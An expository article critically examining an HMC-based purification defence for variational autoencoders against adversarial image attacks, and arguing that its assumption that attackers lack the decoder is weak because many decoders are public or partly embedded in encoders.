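# Adversarial defences that assume the attacker lacks the decoder

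## Encoders, decoders and what an attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial input is an ordinary input, most often an image, with a small, carefully computed change that makes a neural network handle it wrongly. A person sees nothing odd in the image, or only a little noise, but a classifier gives it the wrong label. One family of defences, called purification, cleans the input, or the network's internal summary of it, with a generative model, which has learned to produce data like its training data. Some of these defences use the decoder half of an autoencoder, and their designers test them mainly against attackers who do not have the decoder.

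Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) write in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* that their defence needs the decoder, "which is not necessarily available to the attacker". To judge this argument, readers need to know what an autoencoder's encoder and decoder do, and which attacks need which.

### The autoencoder and its variational form

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an input x to a latent code z, a vector much shorter than the input. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016), for example, compresses the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into a code of 20 numbers. The decoder maps z back to an output the same size as the input. Training adjusts both networks together until the output resembles the input. The simplest version measures resemblance by the pixel-by-pixel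 distance between the two images.

The variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces fixed mappings with probability distributions. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) assumes that a random process generates the data. The process first draws a code z from a prior distribution p(z), usually a standard normal distribution, and then draws an input x from a distribution p(x|z), whose parameters the decoder computes from z. For real-valued images, p(x|z) is commonly a Gaussian. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), for example, uses the decoder's output g(z) as the mean and a single variance v for all pixels. The decoder can therefore be used both to generate images and to calculate how probable a given image is under any candidate code.

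Running the story backwards is harder. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of codes that could have produced x:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

Anyone with the decoder can compute the numerator. The denominator, p(x), is an integral over all possible codes, and nobody can compute it exactly when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore train the encoder, q(z|x), to approximate the posterior p(z|x). For each input, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the code, and the model draws a code from that distribution.

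What should training maximise? Ideally log p(x), the log-probability of the data, which is out of reach for the reason just given. But for any code z, log p(x) equals log p(x, z) − log p(z|x). Adding and subtracting log q(z|x), and averaging over codes drawn from q(z|x), gives

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. ELBO(x) is therefore a lower bound on log p(x), hence the name "evidence lower bound", and it has a form that a computer can estimate:

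ELBO(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The average E runs over codes z drawn from q(z|x). The first part, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the decoder makes the original x given those codes. With a Gaussian decoder, it equals minus the squared distance between x and g(z), divided by 2v, plus a constant. The KL part keeps the encoder's distributions close to the prior. Raising the ELBO improves the decoder as a model of the data and also pulls q(z|x) towards the true p(z|x).

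*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes a variational autoencoder as "two coupled, but independently parameterized models". Each network influences the other's training, but they have separate weights, and the encoder can run without the decoder once training ends. A developer can therefore release one and withhold the other.

The encoder and decoder are most cleanly separated in a VAE with a single layer of codes. Kuzina and colleagues also study hierarchical VAEs, which stack several layers of codes. In these models, the formula for the encoder's lower layers contains parameters of the generative model, so an attacker who has the complete encoder also has part of the generative model.

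### Computing an adversarial input

The attacked input is x + e, where x is the original and e is the added change. The attacker has to keep e small, and this limit is usually written as ‖e‖ ≤ δ, where δ is the attack radius. The norm here is usually the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A radius of 0.1 therefore lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the range, or about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In their main experiments, Kuzina and colleagues use radii of up to 0.2 on handwritten digits and up to 0.1 on photographs of faces.

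Within that bound the attacker looks for the e that does the most damage, as measured by some loss L. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as a repeated step:

new x = Π( current x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x) )

Here α is the step size and Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Take a pixel that started at 0.50, with a radius of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04. It may end up anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. Suppose earlier steps have brought it to 0.58 and the gradient is positive, so that brightening the pixel raises the loss. The step takes it to 0.62, and the projection puts it back at 0.60. The same happens to all pixels at once, typically for some dozens of rounds. (The attacker is climbing the loss, so "descent"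 is a slight misnomer; it is descent on minus L.)

Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better with another method. Their experiments support the conjecture for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, but they have not proved it.

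To compute the gradient exactly, the attacker has to work backwards through every network between the input and the loss, and so needs access to each of them. That means the encoder if the loss depends on the latent code, and both the encoder and the decoder if it depends on the reconstructed image.

### Which attacks need the decoder

Kuzina and colleagues build access into their definition of an attack. They write f for the part of the model that the attacker has, and Δ for a measure of difference between two of its outputs. An attacker with no particular goal chooses e to make Δ between f(x + e) and f(x) as large as possible; they call this setting unsupervised. An attacker with a target input x′ in mind makes Δ between f(x + e) and f(x′) as small as possible, the supervised setting. Their list of published attacks, sorted by the networks each one runs through, looks like this:

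| Attack | What the attacker tries to alter | Measure of difference | Aim | Networks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent-space attack | distribution of codes | KL divergence | match a target | encoder |
| Unsupervised encoder attack | distribution of codes | symmetric KL divergence | largest change | encoder |
| PGD attack, used only while training a VAE | distribution of codes | Wasserstein distance | largest change | encoder |
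| Attack on a classifier of the code | predicted label | cross-entropy | wrong label | encoder and classifier |
| Targeted output attack | reconstruction | squared distance | match a target | encoder and decoder |
| Maximum-damage attack | reconstruction | squared distance | largest change | encoder and decoder |

Four of the six never use the decoder, partly for historical reasons. In one of the first attacks on autoencoders, Tabacof and colleagues wanted the model to turn a slightly altered image into a completely different one. They first tried minimising the distance between the output and the target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then targeted the code, choosing e so that the encoder gives x + e nearly the same code distribution as the target. This worked, but changes of the size that fool classifiers left the reconstruction almost unchanged, and making it more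 similar to the target required a roughly proportional increase in visible distortion.

Working at the same time, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, described a setting in which such an attack would be useful. A sender and a receiver share a VAE and save bandwidth by transmitting only latent codes. The attacker gets the sender to pass on a picture of a kitten, which the receiver's decoder turns into, say, a request for money. Kos and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a copy of the whole VAE, and tried three methods. The first trains a classifier on the encoder's codes and attacks that classifier. The second alters the image so that its code approaches the target's code. The third adapts the VAE's training loss to bring the reconstruction of the altered image close to that of the target. The third method is slower because it has to run the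 decoder at every step of the optimisation. It took 734 seconds for a thousand handwritten digits, against 236 for the second.

The extra work of attacking through the decoder did not reliably produce better results. On handwritten digits, the two methods did about equally well. On photographs of house numbers, with zero as the target, Kos and colleagues judged about 85 of 100 reconstructions to be convincing zeros after the attack on the code, but only about 5 after the attack through the decoder. On faces, the attack through the decoder gave somewhat better results with slightly smaller changes to the input.

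Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, compared attacks on the code and attacks on the output more systematically, using three image collections and 20 pairs of original and target for each. They scored resistance from 0 to 100 by tracing how close the attacker could come to the target for each amount of distortion. A plain VAE scored 25 against attacks on the code and 27 against attacks on the output, so using the decoder gave the attacker no advantage. DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up its image in steps, scored 95 against attacks on the code but only 47 against attacks on the output when run with sixteen steps and attention, so testing it only through its codes would have made it look nearly immune.

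DRAW is an awkward example for the question of access, though. As Tabacof and colleagues mention, it feeds its reconstruction error back into the process, so even its codes depend on the decoder after the first step. The comparison therefore doesn't measure what an attacker loses by lacking a decoder, although it does show that the choice of target can matter a lot.

An attacker with only the encoder also cannot see the reconstruction. He can confirm that the code has moved to where he wanted it, but he has to assume that the reconstruction will change to match. Kos and colleagues judged success by passing each altered image through the full VAE and classifying the output, which requires the decoder.

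*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) assumes an attacker who can alter the latent code itself, and looks for small changes that make the decoder's output collapse. This attacker needs access to the data passing between the encoder and decoder, whereas the defences discussed here address changes to the input. But the attack does show that a decoder is a neural network with weak points of its own. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites work by Kos and colleagues in warning that one should be careful about relying on generative models to clean inputs for other models, since attackers can fool generative models too.

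### Names for what the attacker holds

Suppose a deployed system consists of an encoder, a decoder, a classifier that reads the code, and a defence procedure. A white-box attacker has the parameters of all three networks and the details of the procedure, and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A grey-box attacker has some of the parts, or some facts about them. The main experiments of Kuzina and colleagues give the attacker the encoder and, where relevant, the classifier, which makes the attacker grey-box. The term "grey-box" doesn't specify which parts the attacker has, since an attacker with only the decoder would be grey-box too. "Black-box" is also ambiguous for a VAE, because an attacker who sees reconstructions learns about the decoder in a way that one who sees only labels does not.

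Papers use these terms differently. Mądry and colleagues group black-box attacks with transfer attacks, in which the attacker may know the rough architecture and the training data but has no direct access to the network. By the definitions above, that attacker is grey-box. Their results suggest how much access can help an attacker. The same classifier of small photographs kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against the black-box and transfer attacks.

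An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with the deployed defence in mind. Access to the system doesn't make an attack adaptive. An attacker can have every parameter and still run a non-adaptive attack, by optimising against the encoder alone as if no defence followed it. An attacker may also know that the defender moves each latent code by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampling before using it (the defence of Kuzina and colleagues, or HMC defence for short) but lack the decoder that the sampling uses. He can then adapt only approximately, for instance by training a substitute decoder. To take exact gradients through the defence, he needs to know how it works and have the decoder.

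### The enemy knows the system

Cryptographers have long accepted that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public knowledge. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, published this rule in 1883, and the American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". A designer who follows the rule assumes that the attacker has a copy of the system and knows how it works.

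Kerckhoffs and Shannon both allow secrets, but only in the key, and assume the enemy knows everything else. The intended receiver of a message must have something the enemy lacks, or the enemy could read the message by doing exactly what the receiver does. A key suits this role because its owner can pick it at random and change it quickly, whereas a machine or method that many people use is hard to keep secret and slow to replace. Under the same rule, someone attacking a VAE is assumed to have the encoder and a full description of the defence. The attacker is also assumed to have the decoder, unless a trained network can count as a key.

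## The defence that uses the decoder, and the argument that the attacker may lack it

Kuzina and colleagues defend a VAE by using its decoder to correct the latent code. The encoder first turns the incoming image into a code. Before a classifier or the decoder itself uses the code, a sampling procedure moves it to one from which the decoder could more plausibly have produced the image. The defender doesn't retrain or alter the VAE, so the method works on existing models.

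Kuzina and colleagues assume that the attacker has the encoder and the classifier, and that the defender can't change either but can add parts the attacker can't access.

The defence is based on the hypothesis that attacks on encoders work by finding images on which the encoder, which learned from ordinary images, approximates the true posterior p(z|x) badly. The encoder then outputs a code that is very improbable under the true posterior. For example, a picture that still looks like a 4 gets a code that the decoder turns into a 9. Anyone with the decoder can detect this mismatch and look for a code that fits the picture better.

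Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, describe a similar failure, in which a slight change to the input moves its code into a part of the latent space with little or no density. Kuzina and colleagues' hypothesis also covers attacks that move the code into a well-populated part. If an attack gives a picture of a 4 the code of a 9, for example, that code is ordinary in itself and improbable only for that picture.

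### From the attacked image to the corrected code

The defender runs the encoder on the received image, x + e, to get a starting code z₀, then runs a Markov chain from z₀. The chain is a sequence of codes, each of which depends on the previous code and some random numbers. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods design such chains so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its probability under a chosen target distribution. Here the target is the posterior over codes given the received image, p(z|x + e). MCMC needs the density only up to a constant factor, so p(x + e|z) p(z) is enough.

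Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the particular method that Kuzina and colleagues chose, borrows its moves from mechanics. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, suggests picturing a frictionless puck that slides over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the code, and the height of the surface is the potential energy

U(z) = −log p(x + e|z) − log p(z)

so that probable codes lie in the valleys. With a Gaussian decoder and a standard normal prior, this becomes

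U(z) = ‖x + e − g(z)‖² / 2v + ‖z‖² / 2 + constant

where the norms are ordinary Euclidean distances. The decoder g appears in the first part, which is small when the decoded image resembles the image that arrived.

The puck also has a momentum r, with one coordinate for each coordinate of the code, and a kinetic energy K(r) = ½ r·r. The total energy is H = U + K. At the start of each HMC step, the program draws a fresh random momentum from a standard normal distribution. It then follows the puck for L small moves, called leapfrog steps, of size η:

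r ← r − (η/2) ∇U(z)

z ← z + η r

r ← r − (η/2) ∇U(z)

In exact mechanics the total energy would never change. The leapfrog steps conserve it only approximately, so the program makes a final check and accepts the new code with probability

min( 1, exp( H at the start − H at the end ) )

and otherwise goes back to the old one. If the energy has risen by 0.1, for instance, it accepts with a probability of about 0.90. After T such HMC steps, the defender takes the last code and passes it on.

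Kuzina and colleagues print the kinetic energy with a minus sign, in both the main text and the appendix. The standard form is positive, as in Neal's chapter and in the textbook *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024). An implementation with the minus sign would move the code against its momentum in the second line of the leapfrog step, and the code would accelerate towards improbable codes. The defence could hardly have produced its reported results that way, so the minus sign is probably a misprint that didn't affect the experiments.

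A small example, which isn't from the paper, illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the code is a single number z with a standard normal prior, and the decoder is linear, x = wz + noise, where the vector w has length one and the noise has variance s² in every pixel. Take a one-pixel image with w = 1, s = 0.5 and a received pixel value of 1. Up to a constant, U(z) = 2(1 − z)² + z²/2, which is lowest at z = 0.8. The true posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.45.

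Suppose an attack has made the encoder output z = 2, which is 2.7 standard deviations too high. The energy there is 4 and its gradient is 6. If the random momentum is 0 and η is 0.1, the first half-step changes the momentum to −0.3, the code moves to 1.97, and the second half-step changes the momentum to −0.59. After 20 leapfrog steps, the code has passed the centre and reached about 0.53, only 0.6 standard deviations away from it. The total energy is then 3.96, slightly below the initial 4, so the program is certain to accept the move.

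The defender needs the decoder at every one of these moves, because computing the gradient of U requires backpropagating through g. For the MNIST handwritten digits, Kuzina and colleagues ran 500 HMC steps of 20 leapfrog steps each, which takes about 10,000 forward and backward passes through the decoder per image. A system that only classifies codes would not otherwise need a decoder after training, so its owner has to keep and deploy one to run this defence.

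Kuzina and colleagues give three reasons for sampling codes rather than just finding the most probable one. The most probable code for the attacked image need not be the most probable code for the clean one, so sampling around it may help. The decoder also learned from codes drawn at random from the encoder's distributions, and in many dimensions such draws are seldom close to the peak. (With a standard normal distribution over 64 numbers, the size of their MNIST codes, a typical draw is about 8 from the centre.) Finally, they expect the randomness to make the defence harder to attack, which matters only if the attacker tries to allow for the defence.

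### What the theorem guarantees

The defender never sees the clean image x, so the chain draws codes for the attacked image. Theorem 1 of Kuzina and colleagues puts an upper limit on the distance between these codes and those the encoder would have given for x.

They measure it by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If TV is 0.1, the probability that any classifier reading the code gives a particular answer differs by at most ten percentage points between the two distributions.

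Write q_T(z|x + e) for the distribution of the code after T steps of the chain. The proof travels from there to the encoder's distribution for the clean image, q(z|x), by way of two true posteriors: first the one for the attacked image, then the one for the clean image. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance is at most the sum of the three legs. Pinsker's inequality, by which TV is never more than √(½ KL), then converts two of the legs into KL divergences:

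TV( q_T(z|x + e), q(z|x) ) ≤ A + B + C

A = TV( q_T(z|x + e), p(z|x + e) )

B = √( ½ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) )

C = √( ½ KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x + e) ) )

A is the error that remains because the chain runs for a limited time. B is the encoder's approximation gap on the clean image, so it does not depend on the attack. A more flexible encoder reduces B, which Kuzina and colleagues take as an argument for hierarchical VAEs. C measures how much the attack has changed the true posterior.

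For C, the paper shows that the KL divergence shrinks faster than the size of e as e goes to zero. The proof expands log p(z|x + e) around e = 0. The term proportional to e contains the gradient of log p(z|x) with respect to x, averaged over codes drawn from p(z|x). This average is zero because the probabilities of all codes add up to one for every x. The remaining terms are second order in e if the second derivatives are well behaved. In the theorem, C therefore appears only as a remainder, o(√‖e‖), which becomes negligible compared with √‖e‖ for small enough attacks.

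The bound does not depend on what the attacker knows. If A, B and C are small for every image the attacker is allowed to submit, the defence works just as well against an attacker who has the decoder. But there are two obstacles to using the theorem this way.

The first obstacle is A. In the slides for their conference talk, Kuzina and colleagues label this term "Goes to 0 with t", where t is the number of steps. That is correct for a fixed image, but in practice the defender fixes the number of steps before the attacker chooses the image. The image determines both where the chain starts, through the encoder, and the shape of the surface U on which the chain moves. If the attacker finds an image for which the chain starts in one valley while nearly all the probability lies in another, behind a high ridge, A can stay close to 1 for any number of steps the defender can practically run. Searching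 directly for such an image requires the decoder, although an attacker may also find one without looking for it.

The other obstacle is that the result for C is asymptotic. It describes what happens as the attack radius goes to zero, so it gives no figure for a radius of 0.1.

### How small is a small attack?

In the linear model from above, one can calculate C exactly. The true posterior for an image x is a normal distribution with mean w·x/(1 + s²) and variance s²/(1 + s²). An attack e shifts the mean by w·e/(1 + s²) and leaves the variance alone, and the KL divergence between the clean and the attacked posterior is

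KL = (w·e)² / ( 2 s² (1 + s²) )

The table lists this divergence, the resulting value of C, and the actual TV between the two posteriors when every pixel changes by 0.1. In the last row, all 784 pixels of an MNIST-sized image have equal weight, so each entry of w is 1/28 and w·e is 2.8.

| Illustration | w·e | KL | C | Actual TV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel, s = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
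| One pixel, s = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 784 pixels, s = 0.5 | 2.8 | 12.5 | 2.50 | 0.99 |

In the first row, the bound is useful. In the second, a decoder with less noise ties the code more tightly to the pixel, so the same change has a much larger effect. In the third, C alone is 2.5, and TV can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. The actual distance is 0.99, so this isn't caused by looseness in Pinsker's inequality. The two posteriors hardly overlap, and even a chain that converges perfectly would produce the wrong codes.

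An attack can do harm in two ways. It can exploit an encoder error so that the image gets a code that doesn't fit it, which sampling can repair. It can also change the image enough that a different code fits it best under the VAE. Sampling can't repair this, because changing the image also changes the chain's target.

The third row is a worst case, since every pixel changes in the most damaging direction given w. If the attacker picked the sign of each pixel's change at random, (w·e)² would average 0.01 and the KL divergence 0.016, as in the first row. Keeping w secret doesn't prevent the worst case, because a well-trained encoder in this model outputs the mean w·x/(1 + s²), whose gradient points along w. An attacker with only the encoder can therefore find the same pixel changes.

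Real decoders are far from linear and real codes have dozens of coordinates, so these figures are not estimates for an actual VAE. But they show that a change of a tenth of the brightness range, which Kuzina and colleagues treat as moderate, can lie well outside the region where the theorem gives any protection. Experiments are needed to determine how well the defence works at such radii.

### The tests and their results

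Kuzina and colleagues ran their main tests on single-layer VAEs and three collections of small images: MNIST, Fashion MNIST (grey pictures of clothes and shoes) and ColorMNIST (MNIST digits in seven colours). They took 50 test images from each collection, spread evenly over the classes, and attacked each image from 10 random starting points with 50 steps of projected gradient descent, which gave 500 attacked images per collection and radius.

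They attacked each model in two ways. The first was the unsupervised encoder attack from *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021), which pushes the image's code distribution as far as possible from the original. They scored it by comparing the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images with MS-SSIM, a measure of structural similarity at several scales that equals 1 for identical images. The second attack targeted a linear classifier that reads the encoder's mean codes. They scored it by adversarial accuracy, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the predicted class. They did not adapt either attack to the HMC defence.

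In the table, each pair of numbers gives the score of the plain VAE, then the score with the defence.

| Collection and score | No attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, similarity | – | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.36 → 0.76 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.08 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.19 |
| Fashion MNIST, similarity | – | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
| Fashion MNIST, accuracy | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.01 → 0.13 |
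| ColorMNIST, similarity | – | 0.36 → 0.96 | 0.19 → 0.90 |
| ColorMNIST, accuracy on digits | 1.00 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 0.16 | 0.02 → 0.11 |
| ColorMNIST, accuracy on colours | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 0.68 | 0.06 → 0.62 |

The defence does best at restoring reconstructions. On MNIST and ColorMNIST, the gains are large, many times the standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03. On Fashion MNIST, the similarity rises by only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.03 on each figure, so chance may account for part of the increase.

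The defence improves classification accuracy under attack, but the protection is still weak. At radius 0.1 on MNIST, three out of four attacks still succeed, and the accuracy of 0.25 isn't far above the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten digits. Colour classification on ColorMNIST is the exception, perhaps because colour is coarse enough for even an imprecise code to preserve.

Kuzina and colleagues also compared their defence with two ways of training a more robust VAE. A β-VAE multiplies the KL term of the training objective by a factor β, and a β-TCVAE puts extra weight on the part of the KL term that measures dependence between the coordinates of the code. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the β-VAE scored 0.75 for similarity and the β-TCVAE scored 0.70, against 0.88 for the plain VAE with HMC. Adding HMC to these models also raised their scores, to 0.84 and 0.79.

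The defence compared less favourably with earlier methods on ColorMNIST. Earlier researchers had trained encoders to give similar codes to similar images, and had reported much higher accuracy. On digits, the best of these "smooth encoders" reached 0.95 on clean images, 0.92 at radius 0.1 and 0.87 at radius 0.2. Kuzina and colleagues copied these figures from the earlier work without rerunning the models. They also found that the reported reconstruction errors were about five times those of their own plain VAE, and suspected a mistake in the earlier papers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that sampling is the best available protection for a classifier.

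For larger images they used NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE, with publicly released weights for CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. With this model, the chain updates the codes of all layers together. The defence made the reconstructions of clean and attacked faces more similar at both radii they tried, 0.05 and 0.1. They tested only 20 photographs, with 10 attacks on each.

The defence's designers tested whether it works for the reason they had in mind by comparing how probable different codes are under the true posterior for the clean image. Nobody can compute that posterior directly, but its unknown constant cancels in the ratio of its values at two codes. For 500 attacks on MNIST at radius 0.1, they calculated the ratio of the clean image's code to the attacked image's code, before and after 500 HMC steps. The ratios were lower after sampling, so the corrected codes were more probable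 for the clean image, as the hypothesis predicts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any difference between the two distributions gave a p-value of 0.029. If each distribution contains all 500 values, that p-value corresponds to a maximum gap of about nine percentage points between the cumulative curves. This is evidence for the hypothesis, but the effect is modest, and smaller than one would expect from the improvement in the reconstructions.

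### What the defence costs

In the abstract, Kuzina and colleagues state that performance on unattacked inputs "is not decreased". This is true of reconstruction, where applying HMC reduced the squared error on clean MNIST images from 579 to 478 and also reduced it on the other two datasets. But it is not true of classification, where the "No attack" column shows that accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76 on MNIST, from 0.78 to 0.56 on Fashion MNIST, and from 1.00 to 0.42 on the digits of ColorMNIST.

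Kuzina and colleagues don't explain the drop. A likely reason is that the classifier was trained on the encoder's mean codes but then receives random draws from a somewhat different distribution. If so, training the classifier on codes that have gone through HMC might reverse some of the drop.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On MNIST at radius 0.1, it gains 17 percentage points on attacked images and loses 14 on clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if attackers tamper with more than about 45% of the images. The break-even point is about 61% on Fashion MNIST and about 83% for the digits of ColorMNIST. Few systems face attacks that often. An owner might still accept the loss if errors under attack do far more harm than ordinary ones, or might run the defence only on images that already look suspicious.

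The other cost is time. On MNIST, 500 HMC steps raise the time per image from 0.0001 to 0.05 seconds, which many users wouldn't notice. With NVAE on faces, 500 steps raise it from 0.43 to 31.6 seconds, and the 1,000 steps that Kuzina and colleagues used in their tests on faces take 63 seconds. A shorter chain may do almost as well. On MNIST and ColorMNIST they found a clear improvement from the first 100 steps and none from going on to 200. With NVAE, 100 steps take 6.5 seconds. (The plateau doesn't prove that the chain has converged, since a chain trapped in the wrong valley would stop improving too.)

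Kuzina's doctoral thesis, *Mapping the Invisible* (2026), lists among its results a way to make learned representations robust to adversarial attack. These figures support that claim for reconstructions of MNIST and ColorMNIST, as long as the attacker ignores the defence. The claim is too strong for digit classification, even against such an attacker.

### The argument for testing without the decoder

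All the results so far come from attackers who optimise against the encoder, or the encoder and classifier, as if no sampling followed. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge this openly. They call the assumption reasonable on the ground that the defence requires the decoder, and they add a test in which the attacker does take the sampling into account. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The defence needs the decoder.
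2. The attacker may not have the decoder.
3. Without the decoder, the attacker cannot allow for the defence.
4. So attacks on the encoder alone are a fair test of the defence.
5. As a fallback: even an attacker who does allow for the defence finds it hard to beat.

Premise 1 is true by construction, because the energy U contains p(x + e|z), which nobody can compute without the decoder or a replacement for it. But the premise is about the defender, and the argument works only if it is also true of the attacker.

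Premise 2 is about how people build and release VAEs, and neither the theorem nor the experiments are evidence for or against it. It is also too weak to support the conclusion. If some attackers lack the decoder, that justifies including them in the tests, but leaving out attackers who have it would require showing that they are rare or that the owner can keep the decoder from them. Other researchers had already considered attackers with the decoder, in two published attacks that run through it.

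Premise 3 conflates knowing about the defence with being able to compute it. Kuzina and colleagues published the method along with the source code for the attacks and the defence. An attacker who has read the paper knows that a chain will move the code towards whatever fits the image best, and can look for changes that survive this correction. But without the decoder he can't calculate exact gradients through the chain. Premise 3 is therefore plausible if "allow for" means an exact calculation, but much less plausible if a rough approximation is good enough.

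Even if premises 2 and 3 hold, 4 follows only if the attack on the encoder was a strong one of its kind. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that standard attacks on autoencoders often stall because the gradient fades as it passes back through certain layers, which makes the models look more robust than they are. They also offer the HMC defence as an example for evaluators to test with full knowledge of how it works.

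Premise 5 doesn't depend on the others. If it is true, premises 2 and 3 are unnecessary, and the owner of the VAE can publish the decoder without weakening the defence. If it is false, the scores in the table apply only while the attacker has neither the decoder nor a good enough replacement.

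## Whether the decoder is in fact withheld

Whether an attacker can get the decoder depends on who distributes the model, what form it is distributed in, and whose computer it runs on. When Kuzina and colleagues state their assumption that the attacker lacks the decoder, they give no example of a system with a private decoder. Anyone can download the decoder for one of the models they tested.

### Decoders that anyone can download

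That model is NVAE, which Kuzina and colleagues tested on faces. They took its code and trained weights from Nvidia's official public repository and give the address in a footnote. An attacker could have downloaded the same files and had the exact decoder the defence used. For NVAE, then, premise 2 amounts to assuming that the attacker doesn't look for these files.

In *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, Child (2020) also released source code and trained models for a hierarchical VAE whose deepest version has 78 layers of codes. Publishing only the encoder would have made little sense in either case, because people want these models mainly for generating images, which requires the decoder, and researchers need the decoder's p(x|z) to check the published likelihoods.

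Many more public decoders belong to latent diffusion models, the kind of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. Such a model consists of an autoencoder, made up of an encoder and a decoder, and a denoiser, a network that works on the codes. To edit a photograph, the program encodes it, adds noise to the code, uses the denoiser to remove the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt, and decodes the result. This requires all three networks, so a developer who wants people to run the model on their own computers has to give them the decoder.

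In *VOID*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, so they had full access to both autoencoders. They also tested two newer models, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, but report no retraining of their autoencoders, so the evidence that users hold the FLUX decoders is less direct.

Developers also reuse autoencoders. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* that the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.0 is essentially a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5. If a company fine-tunes a public autoencoder and keeps the result private, an attacker still has access to a closely related decoder.

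### Encoders that contain part of the decoder

In the deep designs that now dominate among hierarchical VAEs, a developer who publishes only the encoder also reveals much of the generative network.

A hierarchical VAE generates an image from the top down. The top layers of codes hold few numbers and set the overall layout, and the lower layers fill in detail. In Child's model of face photographs, the first several layers almost completely determine the global features, although they contain less than 1% of the code. Each layer has its own prior, which depends on the layers above it:

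p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂|z₁) p(z₃|z₁, z₂) …

A top-down network computes these priors one after another. The encoder has to fill in the codes in the same order, and it also takes the image into account:

q(z|x) = q(z₁|x) q(z₂|z₁, x) q(z₃|z₁, z₂, x) …

The encoder needs a bottom-up network to extract features from the image, and then a top-down network to go through the layers. *NVAE* (Vahdat and Kautz, 2020) explains that a developer could build a separate top-down network for the encoder, but that reusing the generative model's avoids the extra computation.

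An early version of the idea appears in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016). At each layer, the bottom-up network estimates the code from the image, with mean m and variance s². The generative network supplies the mean μ and variance σ² of the prior. The encoder's mean is an average of the two, weighted by precision (one divided by the variance):

encoder's mean = ( m/s² + μ/σ² ) / ( 1/s² + 1/σ² )

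If the bottom-up network estimates a mean of 2 from the image, with a variance of 1, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 0.25, the weights are 1 and 4 and the encoder's mean is 0.4. An attacker with only the bottom-up network would get 2. To compute the encoder's actual output, he also needs the part of the generative network that produces the prior's μ and σ.

NVAE ties the two even more directly. Its encoder outputs only corrections to the prior, a shift Δμ and a scale factor Δσ, and the distribution of each code is

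q = Normal( mean μ + Δμ, standard deviation σ · Δσ )

For example, if the prior has a mean μ of 1.5 and a standard deviation σ of 0.5, adding a correction of −0.2 to μ gives a mean of 1.3, and multiplying σ by a correction of 0.9 gives a standard deviation of 0.45. Without μ and σ, the corrections are of little use. Vahdat and Kautz describe σ as coming from the decoder.

Hierarchical VAEs commonly share parameters between the encoder and the decoder. In *BIVA* (2019), a deep hierarchical VAE, the encoder's top-down path uses the generative model's parameters throughout. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) traces top-down encoding from the Ladder VAE to the much deeper models that followed, including those of Child and of Vahdat and Kautz.

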